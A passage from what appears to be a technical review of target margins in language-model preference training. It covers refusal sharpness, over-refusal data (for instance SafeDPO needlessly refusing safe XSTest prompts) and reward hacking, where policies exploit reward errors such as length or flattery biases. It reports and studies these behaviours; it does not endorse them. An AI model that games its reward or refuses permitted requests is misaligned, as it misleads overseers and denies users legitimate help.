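The classifier work supports the general idea of limiting how far apart scores can grow, but its ceiling applies directly to the logits that determine the classifier's confidence. A ceiling on the reward gap limits the difference between two whole answers and constrains the probabilities of individual words much less. Penalising large logit distances at every token during preference training would be closer to the classifier method. The right limit could vary from token to token because, unlike in image classification, several next words can be equally good.

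The closest evidence on target margins from classifiers is the simulation by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, which relied on the matched curve to recover probabilities. A chat model applies the ordinary softmax to its logits instead, so any benefit may not carry over to the text it writes.

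## Evidence on refusals

If margins make a chat model overconfident, they could also make it switch more abruptly from answering to refusing. Testing this requires a measure of abruptness that doesn't change just because a model refuses more often.

### Sharpness and the refusal rate

Refusal sharpness is the slope of the refusal rate against the harmfulness of the requests. Suppose several people grade each request from 0 (plainly harmless) to 10 (plainly dangerous), and a tester records the share that the model refuses at each grade h. The tester can then fit the curve

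refusal rate = σ(k(h − h₀)).

The threshold h₀ is the grade at which the model refuses half the requests, and k is how sharply the refusal rate rises around it. If the rate rises from 38% to 62% between half a grade below the threshold and half a grade above it, k is about 1. If it rises from 2% to 98% over the same interval, k is about 8. Lowering h₀ makes a model refuse more requests overall without changing k.

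Most refusal tests have only two groups of requests, harmful and harmless. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses two measures from signal detection theory that suit such tests. If H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The separation d′ measures how well refusals distinguish the two groups, and c is the refusal threshold. A model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If it becomes more cautious and refuses 97% and 25%, d′ stays at 2.56 while c falls to −0.60. But d′ is only a rough substitute for the slope, because two groups can't show whether refusals rise gradually or suddenly between them.

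Even a full curve doesn't show whether a model is unsure about individual requests. Where the curve shows a 50% refusal rate, the model may refuse half of the requests every time and never refuse the others, or it may refuse each one half the time. Only in the second case is it unsure, and a tester has to sample several answers per request to tell the difference. Whether a steep curve shows overconfidence depends on how much people agree about the requests. Refusing a request 95% of the time is overconfident if 60% of people think the model should refuse it, but not if nearly everyone does.

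### Llama 2's safety threshold

Llama 2's training shows a plausible way for a margin to lead to refusals. During reinforcement learning, Meta based an answer's reward on its safety reward model's score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe answers, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, Meta based the reward on its helpfulness reward model's score. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers with safety scores below 0.15 were unsafe, and the threshold caught 55% of all unsafe answers.

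If a margin pushed the safety scores towards 0 and 1, as it did the helpfulness scores, it would change how many answers fall below the 0.15 threshold. Meta published an example answer that explains how a Ponzi scheme works, with a safety score of 0.21 and a helpfulness score of 0.98. If the prompt was untagged, the reward would come from the helpfulness model, because 0.21 is above the threshold. The scores are sigmoids of raw scores, so doubling the raw safety score would lower 0.21 to 0.07. The reward would then come from the safety model, and training would discourage the answer. Doubling all the raw safety scores would change which model supplies the reward in the same way as raising the threshold from 0.15 to about 0.30.

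After choosing which reward model's score to use, Meta converted it back to a raw score and rescaled the results to a standard spread. The rescaling would largely cancel a stretch that affected both models' scores equally, but it happens after the choice, so it can't change which score is used. A developer could avoid this problem by choosing a new threshold whenever the loss changes.

No one has tested whether a margin in the safety model's loss affects refusals. Meta's margin ablation left out the safety model, so we don't even know how a margin would change the safety scores.

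Meta did publish an ablation of another term in the safety model's loss, one that trains the model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. With a cutoff of 0.5, adding the term raised the share of unsafe answers that the model caught from 73.0% to 90.4%, while accuracy on safety pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. A loss that only compares answers doesn't determine where zero falls on the raw scale, so part of the jump may come from lowering all the scores relative to the cutoff. That would also flag more safe answers, but the ablation doesn't count those. The result shows that a loss term can move a safety boundary, but the ablation didn't test a margin term.

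The amount of safety data also affects refusals. Meta trained six versions of the chat model with between 0% and 100% of its safety data, and false refusals became more common as the share grew. Even with all the data, the model wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but it wrongly refused a much larger share of 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. A comparison of two losses must therefore use the same data for both.

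### SafeDPO's safety margin

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) puts a margin directly into safety training. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who developed Margin Matching.) Each training pair has a label for which answer is more helpful, and each answer is labeled safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, the method swaps the two. It then applies DPO with the loss −log σ(Δ − m) to pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, and the plain DPO loss to the rest. The final version of *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe.

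Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, derive the same margin from a reward that subtracts a penalty C from every unsafe answer. Before any swapping, a vote for the safe answer gets a margin of C and a vote for the unsafe one gets −C. The best gap is then C plus the log-odds of a vote for the safe answer. For example, if 30% of people find the safe answer more helpful, the log-odds are −0.85, and a penalty of 2 gives a gap of 1.15 in favour of the safe answer. This margin adds C to every gap between a safe and an unsafe answer, whereas the Llama 2 margin stretches near-ties most.

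Swapping removes this finite optimum, because every vote on such a pair then counts for the safe answer. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin does not change the set of optimal policies, because the optimum already gives unsafe answers zero probability. Any effect of the margin must therefore come from how training proceeds before it reaches the optimum.

The SafeDPO paper trained a 7B model on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which has about 27,000 training pairs. One automatic grader classified each answer as harmless or not, and another scored helpfulness on a scale where the starting model gets 0 and a model trained with DPO on the helpfulness labels gets 10. With no margin, SafeDPO was already about as safe as competing methods, and the share of harmless answers stayed high at margins of 2, 5, 10 and 20. At a margin of 10, the setting used for the main comparisons, 97.2% of answers were harmless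 and the helpfulness score was 4.9. A margin of 50 reduced helpfulness.

Kim and colleagues added the same margin term to three versions of DPO that don't swap any pairs, where its effect is easier to see.

| Pairs used for DPO | Measure | m = 0 | m = 2 | m = 5 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | Harmless answers | 38.6% | 43.8% | 49.5% | 51.6% |
| | Helpfulness | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 9.2 |
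| Helpfulness labels, safe preferred answers only | Harmless answers | 50.5% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| | Helpfulness | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Harmlessness labels | Harmless answers | 76.8% | 86.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| | Helpfulness | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

Larger margins made all three models safer, but the first version doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a wider gap, because it gives a negative margin to pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe and whose other answer is safe. At m = 10, such a pair has a gradient weight of only 0.00005 at a tie, so it has almost no effect on training. In the second version, which has no such pairs and is the cleanest test of a positive margin, the share of harmless answers rose by 11.6 points and helpfulness barely changed.

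These margins are very large. With β = 0.1, a margin of 10 requires the log-odds of the safe answer over the unsafe one to rise by 100 nats relative to the reference policy. The gradient weight is still 0.99 after a rise of 50 nats, so the margin acts much like a constant push against unsafe answers. Kim and colleagues warn that this can make training degenerate when margins are very large.

A stable helpfulness score in the table also doesn't show that the model kept giving people the help they asked for. In a human evaluation on 100 questions, people found 87% of the starting model's answers helpful but only 50% of SafeDPO's, yet SafeDPO scores higher than the starting model on the automatic scale. Kim and colleagues explain that the training data and the human evaluation define helpfulness differently.

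To check for needless refusals, Kim and colleagues used XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, sound dangerous. The next table adds new calculations of d′ and c, made by counting every harmless answer to an unsafe prompt as a refusal and applying a small standard correction for rates of 0% and 100%. SafeRLHF adds a separate cost model to RLHF. SACPO trains for helpfulness and then for safety, and P-SACPO merges the models from its two stages.

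| Method | Safe prompts refused | Harmless answers to unsafe prompts | Separation d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0% | 14.5% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 4.0% | 81.5% | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| SafeRLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| SafeDPO, m = 10 | 12.4% | 100% | 4.0 | −0.8 |

SafeDPO clearly refuses more readily than the other methods. It also seems to separate the two groups better, but this lead is uncertain. A perfect result on 200 prompts is compatible with a true rate of 98.5%, which would lower SafeDPO's d′ to about 3.3, close to P-SACPO's.

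Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to SafeDPO's strict rule against unsafe answers, which may make the model cautious about prompts that only resemble dangerous ones. They ran XSTest only with a margin of 10, so the margin's contribution is unknown. Repeating the test with a margin of 0 would show how many of the 31 needless refusals come from the margin and how many from swapping and discarding pairs.

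### Refusal training that weakened refusals

Preference training meant only to make a model refuse more can also make it refuse less. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this on chat versions of Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, which already refused most unsafe requests. They sampled two answers from each model to every unsafe prompt in the SORRY-Bench refusal benchmark, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both were of the same type, a small reward model chose between them.

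Training on these pairs with plain DPO, which has no target margin, lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Similar answers are prone to gradient entanglement, in which the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens while both become less likely. Here, some of the lost probability went to answers that complied with the request. Razin and colleagues reproduced the problem with single-word answers by training OLMo 1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. IPO had similar effects in the single-word tests, so giving the gap a finite target doesn't reliably prevent them.

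Razin and colleagues prevented the drop in refusals by filtering the training data. They used the model's internal representations to measure how similar the two answers in each pair were, then trained only on the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers. Refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusals declined again when they kept more. Adding a loss term that keeps the probability of the preferred answers high also prevented the drop, though it raised refusals less than filtering did.

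The trouble here came from pairs in which both answers were refusals. SimPO applies its constant target margin to such pairs, whereas SafeDPO's margin is zero because both answers are safe. This difference matters for real data sets, since both answers were safe in 47% of Meta's safety pairs for Llama 2, and only 18% paired a safe answer with an unsafe one.

SORRY-Bench contains only unsafe requests, so the fall in refusals could reflect a higher threshold, a flatter curve or both. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue that DPO's loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. They propose replacing DPO with a method that trains the model to refuse even after it has started an unsafe answer, and separately removes harmful knowledge. Their evidence has the same limitation, because it concerns resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) rather than behaviour on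 borderline requests.

### Margins for different kinds of harm

In *Cat-DPO*, Yang, Nian and colleagues (2026) give each category of harm its own safety margin, which adapts during training. They argue that treating all unsafe answers alike can produce a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a few categories. Their categories separate harms by type, but testing sharpness would require requests of the same type at several levels of danger.

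No published study appears to isolate a target margin's effect on refusal sharpness, either by varying the margin or by comparing SimPO with DPO.

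## Evidence on reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy's reward keeps rising while human ratings of its answers stall or fall. It happens only if the reward contains an error that the policy can exploit. A margin could make hacking worse by increasing the reward gained from a small error, or reduce it by helping the reward model rank answers correctly.

### From the reward gap to the policy

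A margin in the reward model's loss can amplify a mild annotator preference for length. Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, but one is longer, and annotators pick the longer one 60% of the time. The reference policy writes each answer half the time. Under RLHF, the optimal policy weights each answer by exp(reward/β), so at β = 1 the odds of the longer answer are e^Δ, where Δ is the reward gap between the two answers. Without a margin, the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, and the policy writes the longer answer 60% of the time. With a margin of m = 3, the loss is lowest at a gap of 2.32, and the policy writes the longer answer 91% of the time.

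Small biases also add up. Suppose annotators have the same 60% preference for length, for bullet points and for compliments, and each training pair differs in only one of these. The policy can still combine all three in one answer. Their score differences add, so that answer leads a plain one by 1.22 without a margin and by 6.96 with m = 3. If the reference policy writes the two answers equally often, the trained policy writes the one with all three features 77% of the time without the margin and 99.9% of the time with it. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that 77% of people would choose the answer with all three.

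Retuning β can't undo the margin's effect on every pair at once, because the margin stretches the log-odds of different pairs by different factors. With m = 3, raising β to 5.7 restores a 60–40 policy on a pair where people split 60–40, but gives a 71–29 policy on a pair where they split 90–10. A β of 2.3 restores the 90–10 policy on the second pair but leaves the first at 73–27.

### What whitening repairs

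Many developers rescale rewards automatically. Touvron and colleagues whitened the raw scores for Llama 2, which normally means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. They found this important for stabilizing training and balancing the reward against the KL penalty.

Whitening removes any scale that all the scores share, but it doesn't change the ratio between two gaps. A constant margin of 3 raises the gap of a 60% pair from 18% to 46% of a 90% pair's gap. The next table shows the effect in a simple batch with equal numbers of the two kinds of pair and the same average score for every prompt.

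| | 60% pair, no margin | 60% pair, m = 3 | 90% pair, no margin | 90% pair, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 0.41 | 2.32 | 2.20 | 5.08 |
| Whitened gap | 0.51 | 1.18 | 2.78 | 2.57 |

After whitening, the margin more than doubles the gap of the near-tie and slightly shrinks that of the clear win.

Meta used a β of 0.01 for its smaller chat models and 0.005 for the larger ones. At 0.01, even a whitened gap of 0.51 would lead the optimal policy to multiply an answer's odds by more than 10²². No real run gets that far. Meta trained for 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop, so the final policy depended on how fast the probabilities moved. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p and a reward gap of Δ, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to their log-odds is p(1 − p)Δ. The relative sizes of the gaps therefore determine which preferences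 the policy learns first. A constant margin makes the policy learn near-ties earlier, and reward models are most often wrong on those pairs.

Meta's margins depended on the preference rating, and this has the opposite effect if ratings track annotator agreement. If a pair that splits annotators 55–45 has no margin and a pair that splits them 90–10 has a margin of 3, the reward gap for the first pair falls from 9% of the gap for the second to 4%. Whitening the rewards preserves that change too. The policy is then optimized less for doubtful differences, which might reduce hacking. The danger would come from strong but mistaken preferences, such as when annotators firmly prefer a fluent but false answer.

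### Larger spreads and faster learning

Wider gaps between scores may also help reinforcement learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that if a reward model gives similar scores to the answers a policy is likely to write, both the reward model's score and the true reward rise slowly, however accurate the reward model is. A more accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a less accurate one. The spread of scores, called the reward variance, is measured over the policy's own answers to a prompt, so a reward model that works well for one policy may work badly for another.

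A margin raises the variance, but whitening removes much of the increase. For two equally likely answers, the variance is Δ²/4, so a margin of 3 raises it from 0.04 to 1.35 on the 60% pair. In the batch above, the whitened variance rises only from 0.07 to 0.35 for the 60% pair and falls from 1.93 to 1.66 for the 90% pair.

The theorem shows that low variance slows the increase in true reward, which doesn't imply that high variance raises it. If the 60% preference is just a bias towards length, faster learning gets the policy to long answers sooner. The theorem applies to variance from any source, not just margins.

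In *RMO*, Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026) cite this theorem as a reason to widen gaps in DPO. By "reward margin" they mean the learned gap in log-probability between the two answers, not a target margin. In one experiment, they sorted the same preference pairs into batches in three ways, so that the gaps within a batch were similar, random or as varied as possible. They trained four small models each way and had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with the answers it gave before this training.

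| Batches | Average variance of the gaps | Average length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Similar gaps | 524 | 52.7% |
| Random | 19,107 | 54.2% |
| Varied gaps | 20,524 | 57.3% |

The varied batches did best on all four models, but variance explains this poorly. Going from similar to random batches multiplied the variance by 36 and added 1.5 points to the win rate, while going from random to varied batches raised the variance by only 7% and added 3.1 points. A variance of 20,000 means a standard deviation of about 140 nats, and gaps that large in total log-probability probably reflect differences in answer length more than in quality. The method may work because it gives every batch a similar mix of pairs.

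The experiment also measures a different variance from the one in the theorem, which concerns the policy's answers to a single prompt. The experiment changes how pairs are grouped but not the loss, so it provides no evidence for or against a target margin.

### Reinforcement learning with margin-trained rewards

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* has the most direct test of what a margin does to reinforcement learning. The team trained policies with PPO on five reward models, which differed in how they treated Anthropic's HH data:

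- the plain loss
- an adaptive margin
- flipped labels on suspect pairs
- flipped labels and the margin
- soft labels on suspect pairs and the margin

To make differences between the reward models easier to see, the team removed the KL penalty.

The paper's introduction credits the whole set of methods, including the margin, with more stable training, but the separate runs don't support this for the margin. With the plain loss and with the margin alone, the policy's KL divergence from the reference shot up late in training and fluctuated widely. In the three runs with flipped or softened labels, it rose steadily. Flipping the labels gave steady training with or without the margin, so the stability seems to come from the cleaner labels.

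The margin partly accounted for suspect labels. Each pair's margin was the average gap between the scores that ten earlier reward models gave its preferred and rejected responses. For about a quarter of the training pairs, this average was negative, meaning that the models scored the rejected response higher on average. One such pair, about how to study for a test, had a margin of −5.86. When the reward model being trained scores both responses equally, that margin cuts the pair's gradient weight from 0.50 to 0.003. But a negative margin only reduces a wrong label's influence, whereas flipping the label trains the reward model towards the opposite preference.

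(As printed, the paper's formula puts the margin outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training. This is probably a misprint, since the paper reports that the margin changed the reward model's accuracy.)

GPT-4 Turbo judged the finished policies' answers to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. The policies trained with the four modified reward models, including the one with only the margin, all gave clearly better answers than the policy trained with the plain one. The gains on ordinary helpfulness prompts were smaller. So the margin may have improved the policy without making its training steadier. Rapid drift also isn't necessarily reward hacking, and a normal KL penalty would have restrained it.

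Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of true quality to compare with the reward during training. Researchers often use a larger "gold" reward model in place of people and train a smaller "proxy" for the policy to optimise. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) used this setup and included a margin loss among its baselines. (This is a different group from the Yang and colleagues who developed Cat-DPO.) The proxies were trained on 20,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, and the gold model, with 7B parameters, was trained on the whole collection. The policy was Gemma 2B.

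Yang and colleagues describe the margin as adding some robustness in the best-of-n test, where the proxy picks one of n sampled answers. That is mild evidence against the worry that margins encourage hacking, but best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so any benefit must come from better rankings. Their accuracy results fit that explanation. With 400,000 training pairs, the margin barely changed accuracy on held-out Unified-Feedback pairs (72.1% without it, 72.0% with it) but added 1.6 and 1.4 points on two data sets from other sources.

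PPO is the more relevant test because the size of the gaps matters there. Yang and colleagues report that the gold scores of baseline methods fell early in PPO training, but this doesn't show how the margin model did. The gold model can also miss some reward hacking, because it was trained on the same collection as the proxies. If the labels in that collection favour long answers, both models will tend to reward length, and hacking by length won't lower the gold score.

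Qin and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling, with reward models trained under their batch-average margin. They sampled up to 256 answers to each of 500 prompts. With the smaller of two policies, the win rate peaked at n = 64 for the 410M reward model and at n = 8 for the 2.8B model, then levelled off or dipped. With the larger policy, the 410M model's win rate kept rising.

Over-optimisation would produce a peak, but the margin may not be the cause. The curves compare four sizes of reward model, not different margins, and a win rate measured on 500 prompts has a sampling error of about 2 points. In the Margin Matching study, reward models trained on hard labels without any margin also peaked at n = 64. Best-of-n is also a mild test, since picking the best of 256 answers moves a policy at most about 4.5 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, and PPO can move it much further.

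Meta tested Llama 2, the best-known system trained on margin-based rewards, for reward hacking. Touvron and colleagues scored their policies with a more general reward model trained on open-source preference data, and saw no divergence between its scores and those of their own reward models. They suggest that regular updates helped, since Meta kept collecting preferences on the newest model's answers and retraining the reward models on them.

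Meta's reward models gave Llama 2-Chat a larger advantage over ChatGPT than GPT-4 did, though GPT-4 still gave the final version a win rate above 60%. The gap is a small hint of bias, which is likely whenever developers judge a policy with the reward model used to train it, whether or not that model's loss included a margin.

Meta's training method also limited the margin's influence. Until the fourth of five versions, Meta used only rejection sampling, which fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring of several answers. Like best-of-n, rejection sampling depends only on the order of the scores. Wider gaps between scores could affect the policy directly only after Meta added PPO. Llama 2 therefore shows that a developer can use margin-trained rewards without obvious hacking in a pipeline with several other safeguards.

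No one appears to have published PPO curves of gold score against KL divergence for reward models that differ only in their target margin. Such an experiment should include runs with whitened rewards and runs with β retuned for each margin. Otherwise, a larger margin would look worse simply because it makes the rewards larger.

### Over-optimisation in direct training

DPO and SimPO derive the reward from the policy itself, so there is no separate reward model to exploit. A form of reward hacking can still occur, in which the implicit reward gap between preferred and rejected responses keeps widening while the policy's answers get worse.

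Meng and colleagues acknowledge that, because SimPO has no reference policy, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate. They saw no such collapse with proper tuning, and the KL divergence from the starting model stayed fairly small. They credit a low learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. But they plotted the divergence for several values of β and not of the margin γ, so these results don't show whether a larger margin makes the policy drift further.

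Drift from the reference model isn't always harmful. On Mistral-Base, a smaller β gave a higher win rate despite a larger KL divergence. Meng and colleagues suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not be worthwhile.

The best evidence on target margins and reward hacking comes from sweeps of the target margin γ, in which ranking accuracy or the mean gap kept rising with γ while the win rate rose and then fell. This matches the pattern of reward hacking. However, the sweeps plot quality against γ, whereas over-optimisation curves usually plot it against KL divergence from the starting policy. The sweeps therefore don't show whether a large margin makes the policy worse at a given KL divergence or just moves it further along the same curve. In the second case, a developer could get the same result by training for longer with a smaller margin.

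The film-review experiment by Amini and colleagues offers a little evidence for the first possibility, since positive offsets on every pair moved the policy further than the logarithmic offset did for the same result. But the two formulas also rank the pairs differently.

Ru and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with a different way of widening gaps. They added this term to the DPO loss:

λ · σ((median gap − gap)/α).

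The extra term penalises pairs whose gap is below the median, and α sets how gradual the penalty is. As the researchers raised λ from 0 to 3 on a 1B Llama model, the gaps widened and accuracy improved, but the win rate peaked at λ = 2. They suspect that a large extra term overwhelms the main loss. Unlike the push from a target margin, this term's push fades on pairs with very negative gaps as well as on those with large positive ones, so the optimal λ is weak evidence about the right γ. Still, the experiments agree, which suggests that too much pressure to separate answers hurts quality, whatever form the pressure takes.

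Over-optimisation also happens without any target margin. Yoon and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and others, which found that quality in direct training first rises and then falls as the policy moves away from its reference, much as it does with a separate reward model. That result concerns the KL budget, which is how far the policy may drift from its reference.

Yoon and colleagues compared SimPO with their own method, ConfPO, which computes the reward only from tokens whose probability is below the answer's average, leaving out more than half the tokens. Across models trained with various settings, ConfPO gave better answers than SimPO at a similar KL divergence. They attribute the improvement to avoiding KL divergence on unimportant tokens. A control that selected tokens at random did worse than ordinary SimPO, so using fewer tokens doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

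The comparison between ConfPO and SimPO varies the method and several settings together, so it doesn't isolate γ. ConfPO generally worked best with a higher γ and a lower β than SimPO, and so a larger target γ/β, yet it over-optimised less. This is evidence against treating a large γ in itself as a sign of reward hacking. However, the two targets aren't directly comparable, because ConfPO uses gaps on tokens the model finds unlikely, which are probably wider than the average gap over a whole answer that SimPO uses.

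Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tracked DPO training on UltraFeedback over several epochs in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. For every base model they tried, the win rate against the starting model rose for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. Stopping when the loss on held-out pairs was lowest selected a worse version of the model than the best one available. Developers therefore can't rely on the preference loss to reveal this kind of decline.

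Their remedy, PEPO, includes a target margin with its sign reversed. The loss is −log σ(Δ + λ) with a positive λ, so the model needs a smaller gap to reach a given loss. (This λ is unrelated to the one in RMO.) PEPO trains several models this way on separate parts of the data. To generate text, it gives each next token the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales the results to sum to one. A token is likely only if all the models give it a high probability, which makes it hard to exploit one model's mistake.

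The theory behind PEPO sets λ higher for pairs with fewer votes. If 3 of 4 votes favour an answer, λ is 1.10, and if 30 of 40 do, it is 0.18. The share is the same, but the smaller sample is less reliable, so the method relies on it less. A constant target margin doesn't make this adjustment and sets the same wide gap for a pair with one label as for a pair with forty. PEPO's guarantees hold only for a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and answers, but the reasoning is still a good argument against large margins on data with few labels per pair.

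With enough models in the ensemble, PEPO's win rates rose and then stabilised instead of falling. At each method's best epoch, PEPO's win rate on Mistral 7B was 87.2%, compared with 82.8% and 72.4% for two other methods designed to prevent over-optimisation.

The reversed margin probably contributed little to this. Barla and colleagues replaced the theory's λ with a constant of 0.1 and saw no substantial difference in the results when they varied it, whereas the number of models mattered a lot. This is one of the few experiments that varies a margin in a study of over-optimisation, but a shift of 0.1 is tiny. It lowers a pair's gradient weight at a tie from 0.50 to 0.48 and shrinks the best gap for a near-tie by about 5%. A target margin of 3 multiplies that gap by more than ten, so PEPO's insensitivity to λ is almost no evidence about margins of the size that Meta used.
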